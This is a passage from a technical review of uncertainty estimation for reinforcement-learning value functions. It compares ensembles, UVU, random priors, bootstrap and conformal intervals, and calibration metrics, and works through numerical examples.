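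TUD's spread worked well as a ranking. Without task rewards, DEVOTE visited more of a spiral maze and a wider range of running speeds than any other method tested, and it tied with the best on DeepSea. An ensemble with ReLU priors did well in the maze but gained little on the other two tasks. Removing the cosine prior hurt most on the running robot. It mattered less on DeepSea, because each grid position has its own input and almost any random function can distinguish new positions from old ones. The agent could collect more data in all these tests, so they do not show how TUD's spread would perform in a lower bound on a fixed dataset.

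### Random weights on the data

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) randomises the data instead of the network's input. The method draws one value function by giving each record a random weight, adding some invented records, and training the network on the weighted collection. The weights come from a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over possible distributions of the data. The invented records come from a prior distribution F₀, which the user chooses.

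If the prior has strength α and there are n real records, the posterior formula gives the invented records an average share of α/(α + n) of the total weight, which is 1% when α = 10 and n = 990. The sampling procedure in the paper gives them (α + 1)/(α + 1 + n), which is almost twice the formula's share when α = 1. Even a small share can determine the estimate where there are no real records, so the spread far from the data depends mainly on how much the values in F₀ vary.

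The exploring agent, DP-DQN, keeps one network. Between episodes, it draws new weights and continues training from the previous solution, then follows the resulting value function for a whole episode. This suits exploration, which needs only one sample at a time. Estimating a lower bound requires the spread of many samples for the same state and action, and each sample requires more training. Using the method for lower bounds therefore saves memory but not necessarily compute.

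Vashishtha reports that DP-DQN solved DeepSea with up to 50 rows and matched or beat ensembles on several other exploration tasks. A Bayesian last layer did not solve DeepSea, which Vashishtha attributes to its failure to model uncertainty about its features. These experiments also tested exploration rather than calibration.

### A prediction error in place of the spread

The second family goes back to random network distillation (RND), a 2018 method for finding unfamiliar states. A network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on the recorded data. Its error is small on familiar inputs and tends to be larger on others. RND measures only how familiar the current input is, so in the chain of states from the first section it would miss the uncertainty that comes from the third state.

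The universal value-function uncertainties (UVU) of Zanger and colleagues correct this by training the predictor with TD updates. Let g be the fixed random network and u the learner. For each recorded transition, the policy picks the next action a′, and the program computes a synthetic reward:

r_g = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

If r_g is the reward, then g is the correct value function because it satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. The learner, u, trains on r_g and its own estimate of the next value. It can recover g if the data cover everything the policy will do. Otherwise, other value functions fit the data equally well, and u generally settles on one of them. The squared error (u − g)² therefore reflects uncertainty about the whole future under the policy.

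In the chain, suppose γ is 0.7 and g is 0.4 for action a in the first state, −1.0 for a in the second, and 0.8 for the unrecorded action b in the third. The learner's table entry for b starts at −0.2 and never changes. The synthetic reward in the second state is −1.0 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −1.56, so u becomes −1.56 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = −1.70, an error of −0.70. In the first state, the reward is 0.4 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.10, so u becomes 1.10 − 0.7 × 1.70 = −0.09, an error of −0.49. The error for b is −1.0, and it shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with each step back, as does the spread of an ensemble with independent targets.

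### Why the error matches an ensemble's variance

For infinitely wide networks, the match is exact. Under the same assumptions as for the theorem in the second section, a network that starts as the random function f₀ ends training as

f(x) = f₀(x) − K(x) [ f₀(X) − γ f₀(X′) − r ]

X and X′ are the recorded pairs and the pairs that follow them, r is the list of rewards, and K(x) depends on the data and the network design but not on the starting weights. Putting the synthetic rewards into this formula and subtracting g gives the final error e = u − g:

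e(x) = e₀(x) − K(x) [ e₀(X) − γ e₀(X′) ]

This is the formula for an ensemble member that trains on rewards of zero and starts from e₀ = u₀ − g. Setting the rewards to zero does not change the ensemble's spread. The starting error is the difference between two independent random networks, so it has twice the variance of one. Half the average squared error therefore equals the variance of an infinite ensemble.

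A single squared error is a noisy estimate of that variance, so Zanger and colleagues give u and g many output heads and average the squared errors. At infinite width, the average over M heads has the same chi-squared distribution as the sample variance of M + 1 separate networks. Their experiments use 512 heads, which would limit the typical sampling error of the spread to about 3%, compared with 12% for 35 networks and 50% for three.

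In a network of ordinary width, heads that share layers are not independent, which was a problem for the multi-head networks in the fourth section. UVU partly avoids this problem because g has its own random layers, which stay fixed during training. Even if the learner's features do not distinguish an unfamiliar action from a familiar one, g's outputs for the two can still differ, and that difference will show up in the error.

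UVU is closely related to the random priors of Diaz-Bone and colleagues. The two extra terms they found in the TD reward are UVU's synthetic reward with the opposite sign. At infinite width, if the prior has the same design as the trainable network, the random deviation it adds to a value estimate has the same distribution as the UVU error. UVU uses separate networks to keep the synthetic reward apart from the real one, much as TUD learning uses separate losses. Neither paper compares the two methods.

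UVU gives a variance directly. It can also give samples, which Zanger and colleagues produce by adding each head's error to an ordinary Q-estimate. According to their theorem, these errors have twice the ensemble's variance, so the samples' standard deviation is too large by a factor of √2. Dividing each error by √2 would correct this.

### The task-rejection test

Zanger and colleagues tested UVU on an offline task in which an agent must open a door of a given colour in a small grid world. Each correct door earns a reward of 1 and sends the agent to a random position. Episodes last 50 steps. The policy that recorded the data behaved well when the door was on the south or west wall, but a fixed random network chose the actions when it was on the north or east wall. So the dataset contains most combinations of grid and task, but for many of them it doesn't show how to succeed.

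Before each episode, the agent rejects the four of six colours with the highest uncertainty for its first action, then has to attempt one of the remaining two. The table gives the average return for three maximum grid sizes. Every ensemble member has a fixed random prior.

| How the agent rejects tasks | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
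| RND with errors passed back by TD learning | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

On the largest grid, UVU scored 45% more than the ensemble of three and slightly more than the ensemble of 35. The 90% confidence intervals for UVU and the ensemble of 35 overlap at size 10 but not at size 8. In theory, UVU only matches an ensemble, so its small lead may come from the lower sampling error of its 512 heads. RND did worse than random rejection at every size. In this task, familiarity with the starting position is a poor indicator of whether the agent knows how to finish.

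The test also shows that an ensemble of three does worse than larger ensembles when the agent has to compare uncertainties. On the largest grid, going from 3 to 15 members raised the return by 1.45, and going from 15 to 35 raised it by another 0.44.

UVU still needs an ordinary Q-network to choose the agent's actions, so it is not quite a single network. With the layer sizes in the paper, the Q-network and the learner together have roughly a tenth as many trainable weights as 35 Q-networks. The fixed network needs memory but no training. Zanger and colleagues also timed UVU against ensembles whose members ran in parallel and report substantial savings in computation.

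The returns depend only on the order of the uncertainties, not on their size. The experiment also did not use UVU to lower the value estimates during training. Zanger and colleagues found no benefit from such pessimism in preliminary tests, apparently because rescaling the signals inside the networks already prevented overestimation. We don't yet know whether UVU could supply the penalty on tasks such as medium hopper, where SAC with two critics fails without one. The actions in those tasks are continuous and the policy changes throughout training, so the learner would have to track a changing target that the theorem assumes is fixed.

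## How is the calibration of a value bound measured, and what do the measurements show?

Testing a value bound requires knowing the true value, which is a mean return. A single run of the policy gives only one return.

### Obtaining the true value

With a simulator, a tester can estimate Q(s, a) by averaging the returns of many runs that start with action a in state s. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of a single return divided by the square root of the number of runs.

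A calibrated bound can appear miscalibrated when it is tested with too few runs per state-action pair. Suppose single returns have a standard deviation of 20, while the errors in an ensemble's estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. If the ensemble's spread is also 5, its 90% lower bound is calibrated and lies 6.4 below the ensemble's mean. However, a single return will be above the bound only 62% of the time. The average return will be above it 82% of the time with 16 runs per pair, and 88% with 100 runs. Testing 1,000 pairs with 100 runs of 500 steps each takes 50 million simulated steps, compared with the one million steps in a "medium" D4RL dataset.

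An offline user has no simulator, only recorded returns from the behaviour policy.

Researchers measure coverage in two ways. They can take one trained ensemble and count the state-action pairs for which its bounds hold, or they can take one pair, repeat the data collection and training many times, and count how many of the resulting bounds hold for it. The first way takes much less data and computation. But the errors at different pairs come from the same data and networks and may all have the same sign, so 1,000 pairs can provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent trials.

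### Coverage in a small problem

In *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019) repeated the data collection 1,000 times on RiverSwim, a toy problem in which an agent swims left or right along a row of states and earns rewards only at the two ends. Its rules are known, so the correct values can be calculated without simulated runs.

Their intervals need no ensemble. They estimate the mean reward and the transition probabilities for each pair, solve the Bellman equation with these estimates, and get the uncertainty from a formula. After n recorded steps, the errors in the Q-values are approximately normal with covariance Σ/n, where

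Σ = (I − γP)⁻¹ W⁻¹ (D_R + D_S) [(I − γP)⁻¹]ᵀ

D_R and D_S contain the variances due to random rewards and random next states. W contains the fraction of the data collected from each pair, so rarely visited pairs have larger errors. P contains the probabilities of moving from one pair to the next under the best policy, and (I − γP)⁻¹ passes the errors back to earlier states, as independent targets do in an ensemble. Unlike the spread of an ordinary deep ensemble, the formula also includes the noise in the data.

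With six states and a separate estimate for each state-action pair, the 95% intervals contained the true Q-value 77% of the time after 10,000 steps, 93% after 30,000 and 96% after 50,000. The formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, and even this tiny problem needed tens of thousands of steps for coverage to get close to 95%.

Zhu and colleagues then used 31 states, stored values for only 11 of them and interpolated the rest. Coverage now depended heavily on how often the agent swam right while collecting data. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for the Q-values (averaged over all state-action pairs) and for the best policy's value averaged over all starting states.

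| Chance of swimming right | Quantity | 10,000 steps | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Q-values | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | Average value | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.85 | Q-values | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | Average value | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | Q-values | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | Average value | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

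(The main text labels the 0.85 results as 0.80.) At 0.90, a thousand times as much data raised the coverage of the average value only from 25% to 29%, so the amount of data does not reliably indicate whether a bound holds. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the small gain, but an agent that swims right so often probably leaves some states on the left almost unvisited.

Even the 95% figures in this table are less reassuring than they look, because the theory for the interpolated case concerns the values the method would reach with unlimited data. These values can differ from the true values, and the intervals do not account for the difference.

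### Width, and coverage within groups

Coverage does not measure how wide the intervals are. In another test with six states and 10,000 steps, Zhu and colleagues compared a random policy with one that concentrates on the data most useful for estimating the average value. The Q-value intervals were valid under both policies, with 97% coverage, but their average length was 1.84 under the random policy and 0.32 under the other, a nearly sixfold difference in precision.

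*Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) describes how a prediction can be calibrated but useless. If 90% of the true values in a test are above 3, a 90% lower bound of 3 for every state-action pair has the right coverage, but it cannot help an agent choose an action. The paper uses the term average calibration for correct coverage over the whole test. Group calibration is stricter and requires the right coverage within chosen subsets of the inputs. For an offline agent, the obvious subsets are the recorded actions and the unrecorded actions that its policy prefers.

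The strictest version, individual calibration, requires correct probabilities at every input, and Chung and colleagues note that it usually cannot be verified with a finite dataset. For a value bound, it has no meaning after a single training run, because each state-action pair has one true value, which is either above the bound or below it. A probability of 90% can therefore only refer to repeated data collection or training.

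### Bootstrap intervals for a whole policy

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. Researchers in this field report coverage for a policy's average value over its starting states, not for individual actions.

Fitted Q-evaluation, a common estimator, learns the Q-function of a fixed policy by repeated regression on TD targets. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) gives a procedure for putting a bootstrap interval around its estimate. The procedure computes an estimate v from the full dataset, then refits on many resampled versions of the data and records each new estimate minus v. The 90% interval runs from v minus the 95% quantile of these differences to v minus the 5% quantile. If v is 10 and the 5% and 95% quantiles are −1 and 3, the interval is 7 to 11. It extends further below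 v than above it because the refits overshot v more than they undershot it, and v has probably overshot the true value in the same way.

This method also needs many value functions, because each refit trains another one. A 95% interval that runs from the lowest estimate to the highest needs at least 39 refits, by the counting rule for the minimum of an ensemble.

*Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) measured coverage on Cliff Walking, a small grid world. Coverage approached the stated level as the number of recorded episodes grew. With ten episodes, the intervals were too narrow, and the paper advises using the method with more than 50.

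The guarantees for bootstrap confidence intervals hold only in the limit of large datasets, as *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) adds that the data must also cover enough of what the new policy would do. Kostrikov and Nachum acknowledge that real datasets often fail these conditions, but after modifying the method to reduce the effect of these failures, they still obtained accurate intervals in a variety of settings, including continuous control with little data. Bootstrapping can therefore work for neural value functions, but the evidence is for intervals on each policy's average value, where errors at individual actions can partly cancel.

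### Log-likelihood and correlation with the error

The log-likelihood takes into account how far each estimate misses, not just whether the bound holds. If an ensemble states a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the negative log-likelihood of the true value Q is

½ log(2πσ²) + (Q − m)² / 2σ²

Lower values are better. The second term is large when the spread σ is too small, and the first term is large when σ is too big. For given means, an ensemble does best on average when σ matches the size of its actual errors.

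But the score also rewards accurate means, which can hide poor calibration. Suppose one ensemble has errors with a standard deviation of 1 but a predicted standard deviation of 2, while another has errors with a standard deviation of 3 and a predicted standard deviation of 3. The first scores 1.74 on average and the second 2.52. Lower is better, so the first ranks higher even though its "90%" lower bound holds 99.5% of the time.

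Chung and colleagues prove a related result for the pinball loss, the usual score for a quantile such as a 90% lower bound. For any model that is perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, another model has a lower loss on the same data but worse calibration. In one of their tests, a network's loss on new data kept falling while its calibration got worse.

Some researchers, including Diaz-Bone and colleagues, report the correlation between the spread and the size of the error. This correlation ignores the scale of the spread, so it cannot be used to check whether a bound holds. It can also be low for a perfect spread, because errors vary by chance even when their standard deviation is known. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half the pairs and 2 for the other half, and the ensemble's spread matches these values, the correlation between the spread and the absolute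 error is only 0.39.

Correlations are hard to compare between methods because each method makes different errors. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) raise the same objection to scores that measure how well image classifiers detect their own mistakes. Each classifier misclassifies different images, so each is scored on a different problem. They also warn that expected calibration error is biased, possibly by a different amount for each model. Small differences in this error, such as those between the CIFAR-10 ensembles of Jordahn and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that one method is better calibrated than another.

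### Joint predictions

All these measures assess one prediction at a time, whereas a joint prediction covers several outcomes together. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* uses a simple bandit problem to show why this can matter. All but one of the actions give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability on each try. The last action always gives the same reward, but the agent does not know whether it is 0 or 1. Predictions for a single try are therefore the same for every action, with a 50% chance of a reward of 1. Over two tries, the chance of getting 1 both times is 50% for the last action and 25% for each of the others. The agent needs this joint prediction to recognize that trying the last action once would show what its reward always is.

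The same paper compared six methods, including ensembles, dropout and the epinet, on the Neural Testbed. After tuning, most of them were statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary network on single predictions, but they differed clearly on joint predictions for ten inputs. Performance on a separate bandit problem had a correlation of −0.01 with the quality of single predictions and 0.73 with the quality of joint predictions. The pattern was the same on the bsuite tasks.

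The correlation between errors also matters when an agent compares two actions. Suppose each value estimate has a standard deviation of 2 and the first mean is higher by 2. If the errors are independent and normal, the first action is better with a probability of 76%. If they have a correlation of 0.9, the probability is 99%. The two separate intervals can have the same coverage in both cases. Many offline algorithms, however, give each action its own lower bound and never use the correlation. The Neural Testbed result is therefore strong evidence about what exploring agents need, but little evidence about whether such a lower bound holds.

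### The deep ensemble equivalent

Ashukha and colleagues proposed the deep ensemble equivalent to measure how many networks a method that uses less compute can replace. It is the smallest number of independently trained networks that would score as well as the method under test. If 50 samples from one network score the same as an ensemble of three, the deep ensemble equivalent is 3.

The score is a log-likelihood after recalibration. For each method, the researchers fit a "temperature", a single number that makes all of a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme. They fit it on half of the test images, compute the log-likelihood on the other half, and average over five random splits. Without this step, the ranking of methods can depend on which one happened to have a good temperature after training.

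Many popular techniques needed dozens of samples to match a handful of independent networks. Dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation did worst. They all sample around one trained network, and extra samples soon stopped helping. Methods that collect networks from widely separated points of one long training run did much better. On CIFAR, the number of independent networks they matched rose almost in proportion to the number of samples. In one case, about 70 such networks scored as well as 100 independent ones. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks had not trained for long enough, so the measure depends on how good the reference ensemble is.

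These results come from familiar images. To apply the measure to value functions, a tester would need true values from many simulated runs. The tester would then fit one multiplier to each method's spreads and compare log-likelihoods. This could show whether five networks with Bayesian last layers perform as well as fifty ordinary ones, but not whether the fifty are calibrated, because fitting the multiplier removes any error in the overall size of the spread.

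### What papers on small ensembles report

Papers on small value ensembles seldom report coverage. The offline studies described earlier evaluate their methods mainly by normalised scores, often along with running time and memory. When they examine the ensemble's spread, they usually compare it between familiar and unfamiliar actions, as in DRVF's contour plots.

Recent studies that vary the number of networks follow the same pattern. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that plan ahead with a learned model and use the lowest estimate from two, five, ten or twenty value functions. Compared with ten value functions, the normalised return on the Gym tasks was 0.63 lower with two, 0.37 lower with five, and almost the same with twenty. As with SAC-N, the gain from more value functions may come from greater pessimism rather than a more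 accurate spread.

*UNIQ* chose three ensemble members over five, also on the basis of scores, with one training run per setting. It attributes the lower scores with five members to greater disagreement, which penalised some states too heavily. Sampling theory predicts that the average estimated spread should be only 6% higher with five members than with three, or 16% higher if the software divides by N rather than N − 1. The difference in scores may have had another cause.

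*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* defines calibration as the rank correlation between a policy's uncertainty on a task and its success rate. The number of networks had little effect on this correlation, but that does not show that two networks are enough for a bound that holds with a stated probability.

*PathFM* (2026) reports coverage, but for a model that forecasts time series. Raising the number of sampled forecasts from 32 to 1,024, with the same trained model, increased the coverage of 80% intervals by 4 percentage points. This is close to the increase expected from the larger number of samples alone. If the software interpolates between sorted samples in the usual way, an 80% interval from 32 samples should contain a new sample only about 75% of the time, and one from five samples little more than half the time. Even with 512 samples, PathFM's 90%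 intervals contained only 86.5% of the outcomes, and most of that 3.5-point shortfall must come from the model itself.

### What a single multiplier can repair

If a tester has held-out pairs with known values, the simplest correction is to multiply every spread σ by the same number c. The tester computes (m − Q)/σ for each pair and sets c to the 90% quantile of the results. The bound m − cσ then holds for 90% of those pairs.

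Multiplying every spread by the same constant corrects the overall scale but leaves the ratio between any two pairs' spreads unchanged. Suppose half the pairs are familiar, with a spread of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, and half are unfamiliar, with a spread of 2 and errors with a standard deviation of 10. A multiplier of 4.2 gives 90% coverage overall, with the bound holding for nearly all the familiar pairs and 80% of the unfamiliar ones. If the tester has only familiar pairs to fit the multiplier on, 1.28 is enough for 90% coverage of those pairs, but the bound then holds for only 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

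Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a more flexible correction, in which a small model learns from held-out data how often outcomes fall below each predicted quantile. If 25% of outcomes fall below the predicted 10% quantile, the corrected forecast treats that value as the 25% quantile.

They tested this on a bandit algorithm that uses the same linear regression formula as a Bayesian last layer. The correction made almost no difference on artificial data that fitted the linear model, but it raised the total reward from 208 to 604 on census data that did not. Correcting the scale can therefore help a lot when the formula's assumptions are wrong. However, a bandit algorithm forecasts only the immediate reward, so each held-out record contains the outcome being forecast.

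Malik and colleagues also corrected a model's predictions of an agent's next state, which the data record directly. On the simulated halfcheetah, their agent needed half as many samples as the previous best method. They prove that in problems with finitely many states, a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy on average over the states the policy visits. The proof does not cover individual states, so correcting the model does not ensure a calibrated bound on each Q-value.

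### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction chooses the multiplier c so that the bound holds with a guaranteed probability. With 99 held-out cases, the tester sorts the values of (m − Q)/σ and uses the 90th smallest as c. If the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the bound for the new case holds with a probability of at least 90%, whatever the distribution of the errors. This probability is an average over cases.

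The steps of an episode are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026) addresses a similar problem in models that predict whole functions. Its theorem requires exchangeability only between functions and allows any dependence between points within a function. Reinforcement learning could similarly treat whole episodes as the exchangeable units, but 100 episodes of 1,000 steps would then count as 100 independent cases, not 100,000.

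Some methods calibrate against the TD target, which avoids the need for true values. *UNIQ* measures the gap between V(s) and r + γV(s′) on held-out transitions, takes a high quantile of these gaps, and divides the ensemble's spread by that quantile. The paper describes this as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state. Without the rescaling, the score on the medium-replay hopper data fell from 59.3 to 16.1. But the gap is a poor substitute for the error in the value. If V is too high by 100 in every state and γ is 0.99, the gap is only 1.

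Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, likewise adjust the quantiles of a return distribution to cover 90% of TD targets. Those targets contain the network's own estimates, so covering 90% of them does not imply covering 90% of the true values. They judge the method by its scores on small versions of Atari games. They also caution that conformal methods do poorly on out-of-distribution inputs without more training or calibration.

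Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, come closer to a test against real returns. They add up the rewards from k recorded steps and use a discounted sample from a learned return distribution in place of the later rewards. To imitate the new policy, they resample the recorded segments by weight. For each action in a segment, they divide the new policy's probability of taking it by the behaviour policy's, and the product of these k ratios is the segment's weight. In two artificial problems with γ = 0.8, their intervals had close to 90% coverage, while the learned distribution's own quantiles gave intervals that were too narrow.

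These intervals are for a single return, not the mean return. In the earlier example, where returns have a standard deviation of 20 and value estimates have an error of 5, a 90% interval for one return would be about four times as wide as one for the value. Discounting also makes the problem easier. In the theorem of Gan and colleagues, the loss of coverage due to errors in the learned distribution is proportional to the square root of γᵏ, where k is the number of recorded steps. Using five recorded steps reduces this term by 43% when γ is 0.8, but by only 2.5% when γ is 0.99.

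The weighting also works only if the behaviour policy had a reasonable chance of taking every action, and in the tests the new policy was similar to the behaviour policy. If the new policy prefers an action that the behaviour policy never took, no weighting of the records can estimate that action's return. A short trial of the new policy would give returns for the actions it takes, but not for those it avoids because their lower bounds are too low.

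## How reliable is the spread away from the training data?

For an action unlike any in the dataset, an ensemble's spread depends on how the networks were initialised, how they generalise, and whether they have an explicit prior. A larger ensemble estimates the spread resulting from these choices more precisely but does not correct the choices.

### How three networks can agree on a wrong value

Suppose three linear value functions have two weights each. All recorded pairs have features (1, 0) and a value of 10, so training sets every member's first weight to 10. The second feature is 0 in every recorded pair, so the second weights keep their starting values of −0.1, 0 and 0.1. For an unrecorded action with features (1, 1), the members estimate 9.9, 10 and 10.1. The spread is 0.1, and the lower bound with β = 4 is 9.6. If the true value is 5, all three members overestimate it by about 5.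 If the second weights had started from a distribution with a standard deviation of 5, the same data would typically have given a spread of about 5.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives the general formula for linear models with more weights than records. If the starting weights have standard deviation α and gradient descent fits noiseless labels exactly, the spread for a pair with features x is

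σ = α · |Px|

where P removes the part of x that lies in directions the data cover. If the true weights come from a normal prior with standard deviation τ, the correct posterior spread is τ · |Px|. The ensemble then ranks the pairs correctly, but its spread is wrong by a factor of α/τ, however many members it has. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 records and 256 members, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. It equalled the correct variance only where α happened to equal τ. Programmers usually choose α to make training run smoothly, not to express a belief about values.

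In a deep network, the ranking can be wrong too, because it depends on how the network generalises. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble lost its spread in the gap between two clusters of data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) gives an extreme case with two states. In state A, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state B. In state B, action 0 gives no reward and leads back to A. The dataset contains only these two transitions, which come from the best possible behaviour.

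They apply kernel-based reinforcement learning, which estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded states in which the agent took it. Each action has only one record, so the method gives action 1 the same value in B as in A. With γ = 0.9, that value is 5.26, compared with 4.74 for action 0. The agent therefore keeps picking action 1 in B, where it earns nothing. The method has no random starting values, so a thousand copies of it would give identical values.

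### Anchored ensembles and random priors

Weight decay, a common way to prevent overfitting, can make the problem worse. It penalises large weights, so every weight that the data leave undetermined shrinks towards zero in every member. The three linear value functions would then all estimate roughly 10 for the unrecorded action, with almost no spread. Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, instead penalise the distance between each member's weights θ and its own starting weights θ₀:

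loss = [ Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ |θ − θ₀|² ] / n

The undetermined weights then stay at their different starting values. Pearce and colleagues prove that such an ensemble converges to the exact posterior as it gains members, if the likelihood is a normal function of the weights, the starting weights have the right distribution, and training finds the minimum.

In anchoring, the starting weights serve both as the prior and as the point from which training begins. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate these roles by adding a fixed random network to each member's trainable one, as the epinet later did. Each member also learns from its own noisy or resampled data. For a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, they prove that both anchoring and the added random function give exact posterior samples. Five members would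 then be five exact draws from the posterior, and the only remaining error would be the sampling error of a small ensemble.

The method was designed for agents that have seen no rewards yet. Resampling rewards that are all zero gives only zeros, so every member of an ordinary bootstrapped ensemble may predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues tested this with 20 members on grids of up to 60 rows, in a task much like DeepSea. Only the ensemble with added random functions solved large grids, and its learning time grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows. Pulling the weights towards their starting values gave little or no benefit. They suggest that a penalty on a network's many weights controls its output only loosely, while an added function acts on the output directly.

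The ensemble with random functions was also the only method they tested that earned any positive reward on a task where a cart must swing up a pole and loses reward for every movement. Pearce and colleagues found that anchoring was no better than an ordinary ensemble on an easier task, in which the pole starts upright, and that the number of networks hardly mattered there. The agent in this easier task gets a reward at every step, so it can learn without a prior that makes it explore.

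Priors matter most for small ensembles because a large ensemble can partly make up for a spread that is too small. If the bound is the lowest estimate, an ensemble of five needs 2.6 times the spread of an ensemble of 500 to give the same average margin. Larger random prior functions can provide that extra spread away from the data, but someone has to choose their scale. The experiments of Osband and colleagues tested exploration and do not show which scale would give a calibrated bound.

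### Feature collapse

The prior of a Bayesian last layer does not help if the earlier layers give an unfamiliar action the same features as a familiar one. This failure is called feature collapse. In the earlier two-feature example, an unfamiliar action with features (1, 0) would get the same spread of 0.10 as the 100 recorded pairs. Drawing 10,000 posterior samples would estimate that 0.10 to within about 1% but would not increase it, because every sampled last layer gives the two actions the same value.

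Training can encourage a network to give different inputs similar features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) examines deep kernel learning, which replaces a network's last linear layer with a Gaussian process. This is a distribution over functions that usually gives similar values to inputs with similar features. The training objective rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. In exact Gaussian process regression, the complexity penalty is half the logarithm of the determinant of the labels' covariance matrix. For two records with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 if their features are unrelated and −0.78 if their features are identical. Merging the features of two records with the same label can therefore lower the loss. A value network can also merge different situations, because it predicts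 only one number and many situations have the same value.

One remedy, used by DUE, the model from the 2021 paper, is to make the feature layers preserve distances between inputs. A residual layer, for example, outputs x + g(x). If g changes by at most half the distance between any two inputs, their outputs stay at least half as far apart as the inputs were. After three such layers, the distance is at least an eighth of the original. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) builds the hidden layers from Gaussian processes and finds that their outputs do not collapse if the layers' variance is large enough. However, distance between inputs can be a poor guide to value. Two positions on opposite sides of a maze wall are close together, but one may be much farther from the goal than the other.

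Another remedy is to train several separate feature networks. One critic might map an unfamiliar action onto a recorded action worth 10, and another onto one worth 4. Each last layer would give a small spread, but the two means would have a standard deviation of 4.2. In image classification, Eschenhagen and colleagues found that five networks with Bayesian last layers were better than one at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Members that share their feature layers also share any collapse, which may have contributed to the failures of weight-sharing ensembles on antmaze.

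Separate training does not guarantee different predictions, though. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles on eight datasets of graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The ensembles were only marginally better than single networks, because their separately trained members ended up making very similar predictions. They link this to how these networks repeatedly combine information from neighbouring points, which smooths out differences. Value networks don't usually work like this, but the result shows that networks' design can make them agree even when they are trained separately. DRVF's disagreement term pushes its critics' value estimates apart at the policy's actions, but how far depends on tuning weights.

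A random prior function with its own layers can also preserve some spread because, like UVU's fixed random network, it can produce different outputs for two actions that the trained layers fail to distinguish.

### Tests on unfamiliar actions and states

In an early test of small ensembles, Fujimoto and colleagues trained ensembles of 4 and 10 Q-networks, without added priors, on a million transitions from an expert policy for the hopper. They then trained a policy to choose the actions with the smallest spread, regardless of their value. They argue that this policy would have imitated the expert if the spread had been a perfect measure of uncertainty.

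The policy strayed from the expert's actions with both ensembles, and it performed worse than Fujimoto and colleagues' method, which uses a generative model to propose actions like the recorded ones. The ensembles did stabilise the value estimates, which had diverged with a single critic. The researchers report that the ensemble of ten estimated uncertainty more accurately than the ensemble of four.

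Training a policy to minimise the spread is a severe test, because training favours any action on which the members happen to agree. Adding members makes chance agreement rarer but does not prevent agreement caused by their shared design. However, a failure to imitate the expert does not prove that the bounds were wrong, because an accurate spread can be small for an unrecorded action whose value is easy to predict.

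*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways to add uncertainty estimates to a DQN: dropout, an ensemble, deep kernel learning, and PostNet. PostNet estimates how densely the training data fill each part of feature space and relies on a broad prior where the data are sparse. The agents learned to balance a pole, swing up a two-link arm and land a spacecraft. The researchers then replaced the states with random noise and checked whether the agents' uncertainty rose.

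Charpentier and colleagues found that deep kernel learning and PostNet distinguished noise from normal states very well, while the ensemble and dropout did poorly. Deep kernel learning and PostNet also became consistently more uncertain about real states with added noise. Only PostNet's uncertainty fell as training went on. Disturbed actions were the hardest case, and none of the four methods has a guarantee for them.

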